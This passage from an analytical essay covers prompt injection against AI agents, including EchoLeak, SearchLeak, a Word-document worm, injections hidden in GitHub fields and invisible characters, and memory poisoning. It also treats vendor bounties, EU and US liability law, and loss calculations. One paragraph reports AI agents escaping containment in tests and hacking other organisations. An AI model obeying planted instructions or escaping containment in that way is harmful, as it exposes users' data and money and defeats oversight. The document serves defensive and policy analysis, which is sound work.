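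The best-known prompt injection with a CVE number is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a firm's e-mail and documents. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) explains that the attacker's instructions made Copilot find private data and put it in a web address that led to the attacker's server. The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3. It reports that customers did not have to do anything to get the fix and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

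Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen other products. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular product, so EchoLeak's number identifies one attack route through Copilot, not the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in documents.

In June 2026 Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot could treat text in the address as an instruction to search the victim's data. The attack also relied on a timing error in how the page loaded and used Bing's image search to send the data out. McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, reports that the flaw is closed but describes the wider risk as unresolved. Both can be true, because a vendor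 can stop an attack like this by fixing the timing error or the image search without making the model better at judging whose instructions it is reading.

Other reports lead to repairs that don't last. On 6 March 2026 the data scientist Håkon Måløy told Microsoft that instructions hidden in a Word document could make Copilot silently alter a file it was drafting. Copilot also copied the instructions into the new file, so the next person to use that file could spread them further. Microsoft added several mitigations and upgraded the underlying model, but CyberInsider reports that reworded versions of the attack still worked. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, Måløy published the general method after 144 days without a complete fix, but withheld the exact prompts. Microsoft had treated the finding much like a software flaw, but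 the weakness persisted after the fixes, as we would expect on the susceptibility view.

### Fixes without a number

Some vendors pay for a report of a security flaw without telling customers about the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three agents that work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Guan put instructions in places such as the title of a proposed change, and the agents revealed passwords and access keys.

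Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called its flaw a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of them issued a CVE number or a public advisory for these findings.

EchoLeak scored slightly lower than Anthropic's flaw, so severity can't explain the difference. The companies also left out the number where it would have been more useful to customers. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so nobody had to install anything. Guan's targets included tools that customers build into their own projects, sometimes locked to an old version. Those customers have to update the tools themselves, and their scanners won't flag a flaw that isn't in the catalogue.

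The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established way to disclose such flaws, since they come from the model's behaviour and have only partial fixes. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI vulnerabilities often lie outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. These difficulties are a good reason not to announce a complete fix, but a vendor could still tell customers which versions are most exposed and which access keys to keep away from the agent.

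### Refusals to fix

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities from "abuse risks", a distinction very close to the one between the software view and the susceptibility view. Under the rules, a security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, but an abuse risk is often inherent to a useful feature, so the company should keep the feature and reduce large-scale misuse of it.

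In May 2024 Google gave the second label to a prompt injection in its Gemini assistant and said it would not fix it for the time being. WithSecure, the company that reported it, acknowledges in *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* that Google's existing safeguards blocked the most serious data theft and that the remaining deception was hard to stop.

Google's refusal in 2025 to fix a flaw in Gemini is harder to defend. Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail showed that Gemini would read text in characters invisible to people. An attacker could put such text in an e-mail to change Gemini's summary. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that fixing it would not make users less prone to such attacks. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially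 concerning Gemini security issue* took this to mean that the responsibility falls on the user.

Users can't be careful about text that isn't on the screen. FireTail also found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, while DeepSeek and Grok did not, so language models don't have to be vulnerable to it. Conventional software can remove most invisible characters before a model receives the text. This would block one way of delivering the hidden command in case A, but it would not stop visible lies such as the false invoice in case B.

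Microsoft had a better argument in January 2026, when it rejected four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell. He had extracted the system prompt, got around a ban on certain file types by encoding a file as text, and run commands in Copilot's isolated workspace. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft answered that none of this crossed a security boundary, because it affected only the user's own session and gave no access to anyone else's data. Russell pointed out that Claude had refused the same inputs. HackingPassion's account of the dispute treats that comparison as damaging to Microsoft.

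The comparison shows that a vendor can change the behaviour, but not that leaving it alone would harm anyone other than the person typing. Under Microsoft's published severity rules, extracting a system prompt already didn't count as a vulnerability. Under the same rules, an injection that steals another user's data or acts with that user's privileges is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "important" if the victim has to click. Microsoft would therefore presumably count case A as a vulnerability in its own products, whatever it thinks of Russell's findings.

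Vendors can also refuse to patch a flaw because another safeguard should have stopped the attack. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor did not consider an injection hidden in a filename to be a security issue, since the Workspace Trust feature should mitigate it. This is reasonable if the safeguard works without the user's judgement, but less so if it depends on the user knowing which files to trust.

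### What bug bounties reward

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw, and its rules show which findings a company wants to hear about. The table compares a programme OpenAI launched in March 2026, Google's AI programme as described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, a Copilot contest Microsoft held in February and March 2026, and the policy Anthropic published in May 2026.

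| Company | Findings it rewards | Findings it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time and causes harm or leaks data | Jailbreaks |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data, for up to $20,000 | Prompt injections and jailbreaks that only affect content |
| Microsoft | Critical and important flaws, for up to $30,000 | Injections that affect only the attacker; leaks of the system prompt |
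| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model |

SecurityWeek says prompt injection is outside Google's bounty programme, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door among the qualifying findings. Google evidently pays for what an injection achieves, not for strange model output alone. Microsoft uses much the same test. This test fits the susceptibility view's focus on harm, although both companies apply it through a system built for software flaws.

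OpenAI's 50% threshold makes sense to an engineer, who has to reproduce a fault before repairing it, but it is less suitable for a weakness that appears only some of the time. If an attacker sent 1,000 firms a message that worked on 10% of agents, about 100 firms would be harmed, but someone who reported the message would earn nothing under the published rule. OpenAI accepts reports of agent hijacking even if they don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, so a company can reward a report without first deciding which view is right.

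Microsoft paid less for manipulating a model than for conventional flaws. In the Copilot contest, the top reward for a critical flaw was $30,000 if it involved code injection and $8,000 if it involved "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. Microsoft also excluded any class of vulnerability it was already seeking a broad solution to, so researchers may get nothing for new examples of the weaknesses that are hardest to fix. Its standing programme has the same exclusion and sends reports about OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so someone who tricks an assistant may have to work out whether the model or the surrounding product is at fault.

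Anthropic pays only once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. This makes sense for ordinary code, where one repair often fixes them all. But if the underlying cause is that a model can't reliably separate instructions from data, a strict reading would make every injection after the first a duplicate. Anthropic's payment to Guan suggests it doesn't read the rule that strictly. Under its policy, users are also responsible if they let its coding agent edit files without approval and other software then runs those files.

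The false invoice in case B fits these programmes poorly because it leaks nothing, gives nobody extra access and contains no command. OpenAI's wording comes closest to covering it, since the invoice is text from an outsider that tricks an agent into a harmful action, but a reviewer could reasonably say that it doesn't hijack the agent. So someone who finds a fraud that works reliably on an assistant may have no obvious place to report it.

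### Two rules for release

The two views also suggest different rules for when to release an agent. Under the software view, a vendor should wait until it has fixed every known flaw, while under the susceptibility view it may release an agent with known weaknesses if the risk that remains after all safeguards is tolerable.

The software view's rule depends on what counts as a known flaw. If only flaws with CVE numbers count, the agents that Guan hijacked would have passed. If any known way of hijacking the model counts, the rule would have blocked all 13 models in Gray Swan's competition. The susceptibility view's rule can also fail to constrain releases, because a vendor can call almost any risk tolerable when its customers bear the losses. It constrains them only if someone states the acceptable loss before the evaluation and is prepared to withhold the agent if the result is worse.

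A vendor can apply one rule to flaws in the software and the other to the model's gullibility. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside a web browser. The agent waited for the user to click before running one of nine built-in tasks, which included reading the user's e-mail, but it never checked that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code. Nobody had to deceive the model, and an engineer could add the missing check. A known flaw of this kind should block release, because the vendor can fix it and test the fix. The model will still tend to believe what it reads, and the vendor can only measure how often that leads to failure, so it has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

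### The six agencies' advice

Governments have mostly advised organisations to limit the work they give to agents. On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance (CISA, 2026). They advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices and tests mature, the agencies recommend prioritising containment and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency.

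The agencies recommend starting with a small task and little access, then widening both only if continued testing supports it. If the agent fails, the organisation should give it less independence. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. People who design or run the system should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that decides this itself could be tricked into skipping approval.

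On a plain reading, an assistant that pays invoices from the firm's account fails the "low-risk" test. Yet the same guidance explains how to control high-stakes actions by having several agents agree and a person approve, which would be unnecessary if nobody gave agents such work. The two parts are consistent if the need for approval changes the agent's task to a less risky one. For example, preparing payments for a clerk to send is less risky than sending them, provided the clerk checks them.

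In one of the guidance's scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and, through it, approves payments that an ordinary user could not approve. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a confused deputy.

The Next Web reports that attackers altered a procurement agent's memory so that it would approve purchases of up to $500,000, when its real limit was $10,000. The agent approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. If the payment system had enforced the $10,000 limit, changing the agent's memory would not have raised it.

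The guidance partly fits both views. It tells organisations to manage AI within their existing cyber security programmes and patch problems they find in their logs, but also to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. It warns that controls designed for people don't always carry over to agents, which is a reason for caution about comparing agents to people.

### Limits for agents that read strangers' text

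"Low-risk" leaves a lot to judgement, so some security specialists use a more specific rule. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. EchoLeak had all three. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent no more than two of these properties in any session that doesn't require human approval (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

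The invoice assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' e-mails, can see the firm's records and can send money and messages. The firm could comply by letting the assistant prepare payments but not send them, or by letting it see only the invoices and the payment form. The second design would protect confidential files, but the assistant could still pay the fraudster in case B, because that fraud requires only an untrusted invoice and the power to pay.

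Ariel Fogel, the researcher whose talk Poireault reports, says both rules help reduce the damage but are not complete defences, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties. Lists of permitted commands have also failed, and in some attacks they helped the attacker because the commands needed were already on the list. In other attacks, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it. A limit has to restrict the harmful action itself, and the agent must not be able to change it.

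### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The agencies' guidance is only advice, and so is Meta's rule for anyone outside Meta. But the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places legal duties on companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Article 3 defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of such a product that a cyber threat can exploit. So a vendor can't avoid the Act by calling its agent's weakness a susceptibility instead of a flaw.

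Annex I to the Act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions". OpenAI has written that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so vendors can hardly claim not to know about it. On its own, this requirement might keep every general-purpose agent off the EU market.

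The Act probably doesn't go that far. It applies the ban on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and it generally requires security appropriate to the risks. It also requires products to limit the effects of an incident. A vendor could argue that a known trick is not exploitable in practice if controls outside the model prevent serious harm. That argument would be fairly strong for an assistant that can pay only accounts in the firm's supplier register, but weak for one with unrestricted access to the firm's bank account. Regulators and courts may read the ban more strictly.

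As adopted, the Act introduces its main duties in stages:

| Date | Duty on manufacturers |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available |
| 11 December 2027 | Meet the other requirements, including the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities, the duty to remedy vulnerabilities without delay and the duty to publish information about those they have fixed |

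The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, but the ban will apply to products sold before December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. The Act covers installed software and the remote processing it depends on, but not every service that people use only through a website. An agent in a downloaded browser is therefore more clearly covered than an assistant available only on a website.

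As with Anthropic's bounty rule, it is hard to decide what counts as one vulnerability for reporting. If all prompt injection in an agent counts as one, a vendor might report it once and have nothing new to report after later attacks. But if every successful message reveals a new vulnerability, regulators could receive more reports than they can use. CVE practice suggests a workable compromise of reporting each distinct route to harm, such as the web address in EchoLeak. The duty to publish fixed vulnerabilities should also make it harder for vendors to fix flaws quietly, as happened after Guan's reports, at least for products the Act covers.

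### An expected-loss calculation

A firm that wants to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable can extend the estimate of expected loss per invoice to a whole year:

expected loss per year = attacks per year × success rate × loss per success

Suppose attackers send the firm 200 dishonest messages a year, the assistant falls for 4% of them, and each success costs $30,000. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens if the vendor halves the success rate, if the firm caps the loss from each success at $2,000, and if both happen.

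| Change | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 4% × $30,000 | $240,000 |
| Halve the success rate | 200 × 2% × $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Cap the loss | 200 × 4% × $2,000 | $16,000 |
| Both | 200 × 2% × $2,000 | $8,000 |

If the assistant saves the firm $60,000 a year in staff time, it is worth using with the cap but not without it, whether or not the vendor makes its improvement.

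With these invented numbers, the cap does better because it cuts the loss by a factor of 15, while the training only halves the success rate. A vendor that cut the success rate by a factor of 15 would do equally well on paper, but that rate would have been measured on past attacks. If a fraudster found a message that worked half the time and used it for all 200 attempts, the expected loss would rise to $3 million without the cap and $200,000 with it. Even $200,000 is far too high, so the firm also needs a limit on the total. If the payment system let the assistant send no more than $2,000 a month to unfamiliar accounts, the firm could lose at most $24,000 a year that way, whatever the success rate.

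The cap also sends larger invoices to a clerk, who takes time to check them and sometimes gets them wrong. The table leaves this out, but the cap's protection depends on how well the clerk checks. Suppose all 200 attackers ask for $30,000 and the assistant passes eight of the messages on as genuine. If the clerk approves one in ten of those, the expected loss is 0.8 × $30,000, or $24,000. That is a tenth of the original figure, but more than the $16,000 in the table.

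The NCSC's advice not to use a language model applies when no cap can limit the harm, as with a leaked file, and the firm can't make the risk tolerable in another way.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance says the attack began with a fake job interview and a compromised employee computer (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*). Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers also used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the breach began in June, spread during September and October to the systems of the exchange's wallet developers, and ended in a theft that took minutes.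 Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

The fake interview is social engineering of a person, and no patch would have prevented it. The phishing trials suggest that training would not have reliably prevented it either. The tampered tool is closer to an ordinary software problem, because a company can check, before running a program, that it is the version its maker published.

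The AI tool could belong with either. If an attacker hijacks the tool by planting text that it reads, better training or separating instructions from data might help. But an attacker who already controls an employee's computer may be able to give the tool orders as that employee. Even a perfectly sceptical model would then receive a request that looks legitimate, and only limits on what the tool may do for that employee would help.

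Someone who holds the susceptibility view would ask why deceiving one employee could lead to the loss of $6.3 billion. The equivalent of the invoice assistant's cap would be an hourly limit on withdrawals from the wallets, enforced by a system that neither the employee's computer nor the AI tool could change. A theft that takes minutes leaves little time for a person to step in. Fogel had argued in June that monitoring must be able to stop an agent as fast as the agent can act.

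The case also shows how an expected-loss estimate can mislead. If Binance had put the chance of such a theft at one in 1,000 per year, the expected loss would have been $6.3 million a year, which a large exchange might have thought tolerable. A firm also has to consider whether it could survive the worst single loss.

The rules for vendors might not have helped either. Binance built the tool for its own staff and decided what it could reach. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies supply to others, so it probably wouldn't apply to this tool. A bug bounty would also be of limited use, because outside researchers can't easily test a tool they have no access to.

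## Who is liable when an agent is deceived

When an invoice assistant sends $30,000 to a fraudster, the firm bears the loss unless it can recover the money from someone else. The fraudster has usually vanished, so the firm can turn only to the bank, the vendor or its insurer. On the software view, the firm should ask whether the vendor sold it a defective product. On the susceptibility view, it should ask who gave the assistant the power to make the payment and who was supposed to supervise it. Courts have had few chances to rule on deceived agents, so lawyers mostly have to apply older rules.

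### The same loss three times

Suppose a clerk pays the false invoice. An employer is normally liable to outsiders for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, but here the firm is the victim, so the rule gives it nobody to claim from. It could sue the clerk for carelessness, but the clerk probably couldn't repay $30,000. The bank will reply that it followed an instruction from someone authorized to give it. If the firm owed the supplier money, it usually still does, so it may have to pay twice.

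Now suppose the assistant pays the same invoice, as in case B. In law, an "agent" is someone authorised to act for another person, the principal, and what the agent does within that authority binds the principal. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be an agent in quite this sense. In an analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed the system authorised its conduct. The finance manager told the assistant to process the week's invoices, so the manager's company would find this payment as hard to disown as the clerk's.

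Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because companies could otherwise escape responsibility by replacing staff with software. He cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline lost after arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had not been deceived, but the same reasoning would prevent a firm from blaming its AI assistant if the assistant were tricked into sending a supplier's payment to the wrong account.

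In case A, the finance manager never authorised a payment to the account named in the hidden command. But the bank received an ordinary instruction through access that the firm had set up, and had no way to know that a stranger's e-mail had prompted it. The firm's claim against the bank is probably not much stronger than in case B.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. A customer's permission is also not always enough to give an agent access to an account. According to PYMNTS, a US federal court provisionally blocked Perplexity's shopping agent in March 2026 from logging in to users' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not agreed to it, even though the users had.

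The three versions differ most in how far the firm can blame a vendor. When the clerk is deceived, there is no vendor to blame. In case B, the vendor can point out that the invoice would have fooled a person too. The vendor can't say this in case A, because a person would never have seen the command.

### What the EU's new product law covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), comes closest to putting the software view into law. It requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless, and it counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, extend this to software that people use over the internet and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer (European Union, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024).

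The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states have until 9 December to pass their own laws, and some will miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. The delay matters because one private party generally can't enforce a directive directly against another. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls the German law the first comprehensive revision of the country's product liability rules since 1989 and expects its effect on faulty software to become clear only with the first judgments.

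None of this will get the firm its $30,000 back. Only natural persons can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. The recitals exclude "pure economic loss", which is a loss of money that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property or data. These are some harms that a deceived agent might cause:

| Harm | Covered, if a defect caused it? |
|---|---|
| A firm's assistant pays a fraudster | No |
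| A consumer's assistant pays a fraudster | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| An assistant sends a consumer's private messages to a stranger | Not by itself, though data protection law may apply |
| An assistant permanently deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| An assistant turns off a home's heating in winter and the pipes burst | Yes |

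The table doesn't divide cases by whether an AI system is seen as gullible or as fixable software. The directive covers a hidden command that deletes a photo album but not one that empties a bank account. Most of the frauds in this debate involve money, so the directive, though the strictest law available, doesn't cover them. Contracts and national rules on carelessness still apply.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament is divided on the idea.

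### Proving a defect

The directive sets a demanding standard for the harms it covers. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. According to the recitals, a security vulnerability can make a product defective, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

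The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union has made this easier. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence it has been ordered to produce, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes. An assistant that deletes the family photographs on instructions in a stranger's e-mail might also count as such a malfunction. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could therefore help claimants once it applies in December 2027.

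A further passage in the recitals would let a court find a product defective without examining it if another product from the same production series has already been proven defective. The drafters had products such as medical devices in mind, but copies of an AI model are more alike than any two pacemakers. One successful claim over a hidden command might therefore make later claims against the same version much simpler.

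Many products combine one company's model with another's software. If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The model's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product, so it would presumably argue that the model was safe enough and that the other company failed to put limits around it.

The attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals mention the case of a third party who exploits a vulnerability. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce the manufacturer's liability, for example if they failed to install an update. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit what it owes the injured person.

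### A weakness everyone knows about

Two rules in the directive bear on whether the weakness is permanent, and the first concerns security updates. A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by proving that the defect probably appeared only after it released the product. This defense fails if the product became defective for lack of a security update and updates were within the manufacturer's control. Vendors of AI assistants normally keep that control. If attackers discover a new method after the sale and the vendor could have trained the model against it but did not, the vendor can't escape liability by showing that the assistant was safe when sold.

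The other is the state-of-the-art defence, which lawyers also call the development risk defence. The manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. According to the European Union's recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer itself knew.

The defence therefore depends on whether anyone could have found the weakness, so a vendor can't rely on it just because nobody could have repaired the weakness. A vendor might still invoke the defence for a new kind of attack, but it looks hopeless for prompt injection in general, which researchers have known about since 2022.

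The vendor's better argument comes earlier, when the court decides whether the assistant was defective. A kitchen knife is not defective just because it can cut its owner, a risk everyone knows about. Likewise, perhaps the public isn't entitled to an assistant that detects every lie. This argument is persuasive in case B, because no known design makes it safe for an assistant to believe an invoice. It is weaker in case A, at least for an assistant with predictable work, because a design like CaMeL can stop an e-mail from adding actions to the user's request. A vendor of a general-purpose assistant could answer that the same design would leave its product with little or no use.

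The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect. A claimant couldn't win just by showing that a rival's model resists more attacks, though the comparison might help show what the public can reasonably expect.

### AB 316 and the missing culprit

The susceptibility view leads to negligence claims instead. In most legal systems, someone is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and so cause harm they should have foreseen. A plaintiff could accuse the vendor of leaving out safeguards or failing to warn about the assistant's limits, and could accuse the deploying firm of giving the assistant too much access.

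California has barred one defence to such claims. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". According to an analysis prepared for the Legislature, the concern was that a company might present its own AI system as an independent cause of the harm. Traditional liability depends on human action, and a defendant can sometimes escape it if an independent cause produced the harm.

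Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Suppose a hidden command makes the invoice assistant send a supplier's confidential records to a stranger, and the supplier sues the firm using the assistant and the vendor in California. Neither defendant may blame the assistant's autonomy, but they may still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. PolicyRisk notes that they may also present evidence that others were at fault.

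When an agent has been deceived, the defendant can blame the person who deceived it, so hardly any defendant needs the defence that AB 316 removes. The law matters more when an agent causes harm with no outsider involved, and such cases have begun to reach the courts. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped containment during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' attacks. A judgment in that case may clarify how much care a developer owes to strangers, but it would not settle how to divide a loss between a vendor, its customer and a fraudster.

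The vendor may also be liable under the law of agency. A court allowed discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. If that theory succeeds, an outsider harmed by an assistant might be able to sue the vendor directly, as well as the firm that used it. The theory would help the firm less, because its claim against the vendor depends mainly on their contract.

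### Does admitting the weakness make the maker liable?

A vendor that says its assistants will always be open to deception seems to have conceded that the harm was foreseeable. That damages the defence that a criminal's act broke the link between any carelessness by the vendor and the harm, because this defence usually works only if the vendor had no reason to expect the act. A vendor that has published a warning about prompt injection can't claim that it had no reason to expect one.

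The firm that bought the assistant could read the same warning, so the harm was foreseeable to the firm too. But foreseeability alone doesn't make anyone negligent. Carmakers foresee crashes, for example, and courts ask whether they took reasonable precautions. The dispute is then about what each side could have done to prevent the harm, and at what cost.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality. Failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

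B < P × L

Courts rarely calculate expected losses, but the invented figures used earlier show how the duties interact. The $2,000 cap cut the firm's expected loss from $240,000 a year to $16,000, so it saves $224,000 a year, less any losses from mistakes by the clerk who checks the larger invoices. A firm that went without the cap to save a few hours of a clerk's time would look careless, and a court could reduce its claim against the vendor for that reason.

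The value of a precaution to the vendor depends on what its customers do. Halving the success rate saves each firm $120,000 a year without a cap but only $8,000 with one. Across 1,000 similar customers, that is $120 million or $8 million a year. If the necessary training costs $20 million, it is clearly worthwhile if no customer has a cap but not if they all do. The vendor could argue that sensible customers would have set a cap, and the customers could argue that the vendor knew many of them wouldn't.

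The customers have the stronger argument if the vendor could have switched the cap on by default. A vendor has to build a default limit only once, while every customer who lacks one has to discover the need for it separately. A firm that turns the limit off, or connects the assistant to an account the vendor didn't know about, takes back much of the responsibility. The admission therefore doesn't settle the vendor's liability, because each party is responsible for the limits it was best placed to set.

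What counts as reasonable care will also change. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that care considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are settled. The six security agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks isn't binding, but a plaintiff's lawyer would cite it in court against a firm that had given its assistant unrestricted access to the bank account.

### Warnings, promises and contracts

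Under the EU directive, a vendor can't pass the risk to users by warning them, however clearly, which is what The Decoder accused OpenAI of attempting. The recitals state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. They also treat some careless use as foreseeable, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. A user who approves an agent's hundredth request without reading it is in much the same position.

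A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026 in a case about false statements in Google's AI search summaries. According to Schneier, the court rejected the arguments that users can check for themselves and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The case didn't involve product liability or a deceived agent, and the ruling may be overturned, but it suggests that general awareness of AI's failings won't protect a company from responsibility for what its system does.

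US federal regulators are more concerned with what companies claim about AI products than with what the products can do. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and fraud committed with AI, but should not become an overarching regulator of the technology (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that misrepresent those capabilities.

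Under that approach, a vendor would risk FTC action if it advertised a gullible invoice assistant as immune to fraud, but would have little to fear if it described the assistant honestly. This at least encourages candour. If admitting a weakness only created liability, vendors would have a reason to stop publishing their failure rates. The EU directive reduces that temptation differently. Its state-of-the-art defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a vendor gains nothing by staying silent.

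Between two businesses, the contract usually determines who is liable. Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. If the firm pays $12,000 a year for the assistant under such a limit, it can recover at most $12,000 of its $30,000 loss, even if the defect is obvious. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that these arrangements do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a party that designed or controlled the agent. Still, a firm that wants the vendor to bear the risk of hidden commands should negotiate that before signing.

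### Insurance for hacked computers and fooled people

If neither the bank nor the vendor will pay, the firm turns to its insurer. Many businesses have crime insurance that covers "computer fraud", and American courts have disagreed for years about whether this includes money that an employee sent because of a deceptive e-mail. Four decisions show the range:

| Case | What happened | Loss | Covered? |
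|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal American*, New York's highest court, 2015 | Healthcare providers submitted claims for services nobody had received | Over $18 million | No |
| *Apache*, Fifth Circuit, 2016 | A caller posing as a supplier's representative, then an e-mail, changed the supplier's bank details | About $2.4 million | No |
| *Medidata*, Second Circuit, 2018 | Forged e-mails appeared in the company's system under its president's name | About $4.8 million | Yes |
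| *American Tooling*, Sixth Circuit, 2018 | Someone posing as a supplier e-mailed new bank details | About $834,000 | Yes |

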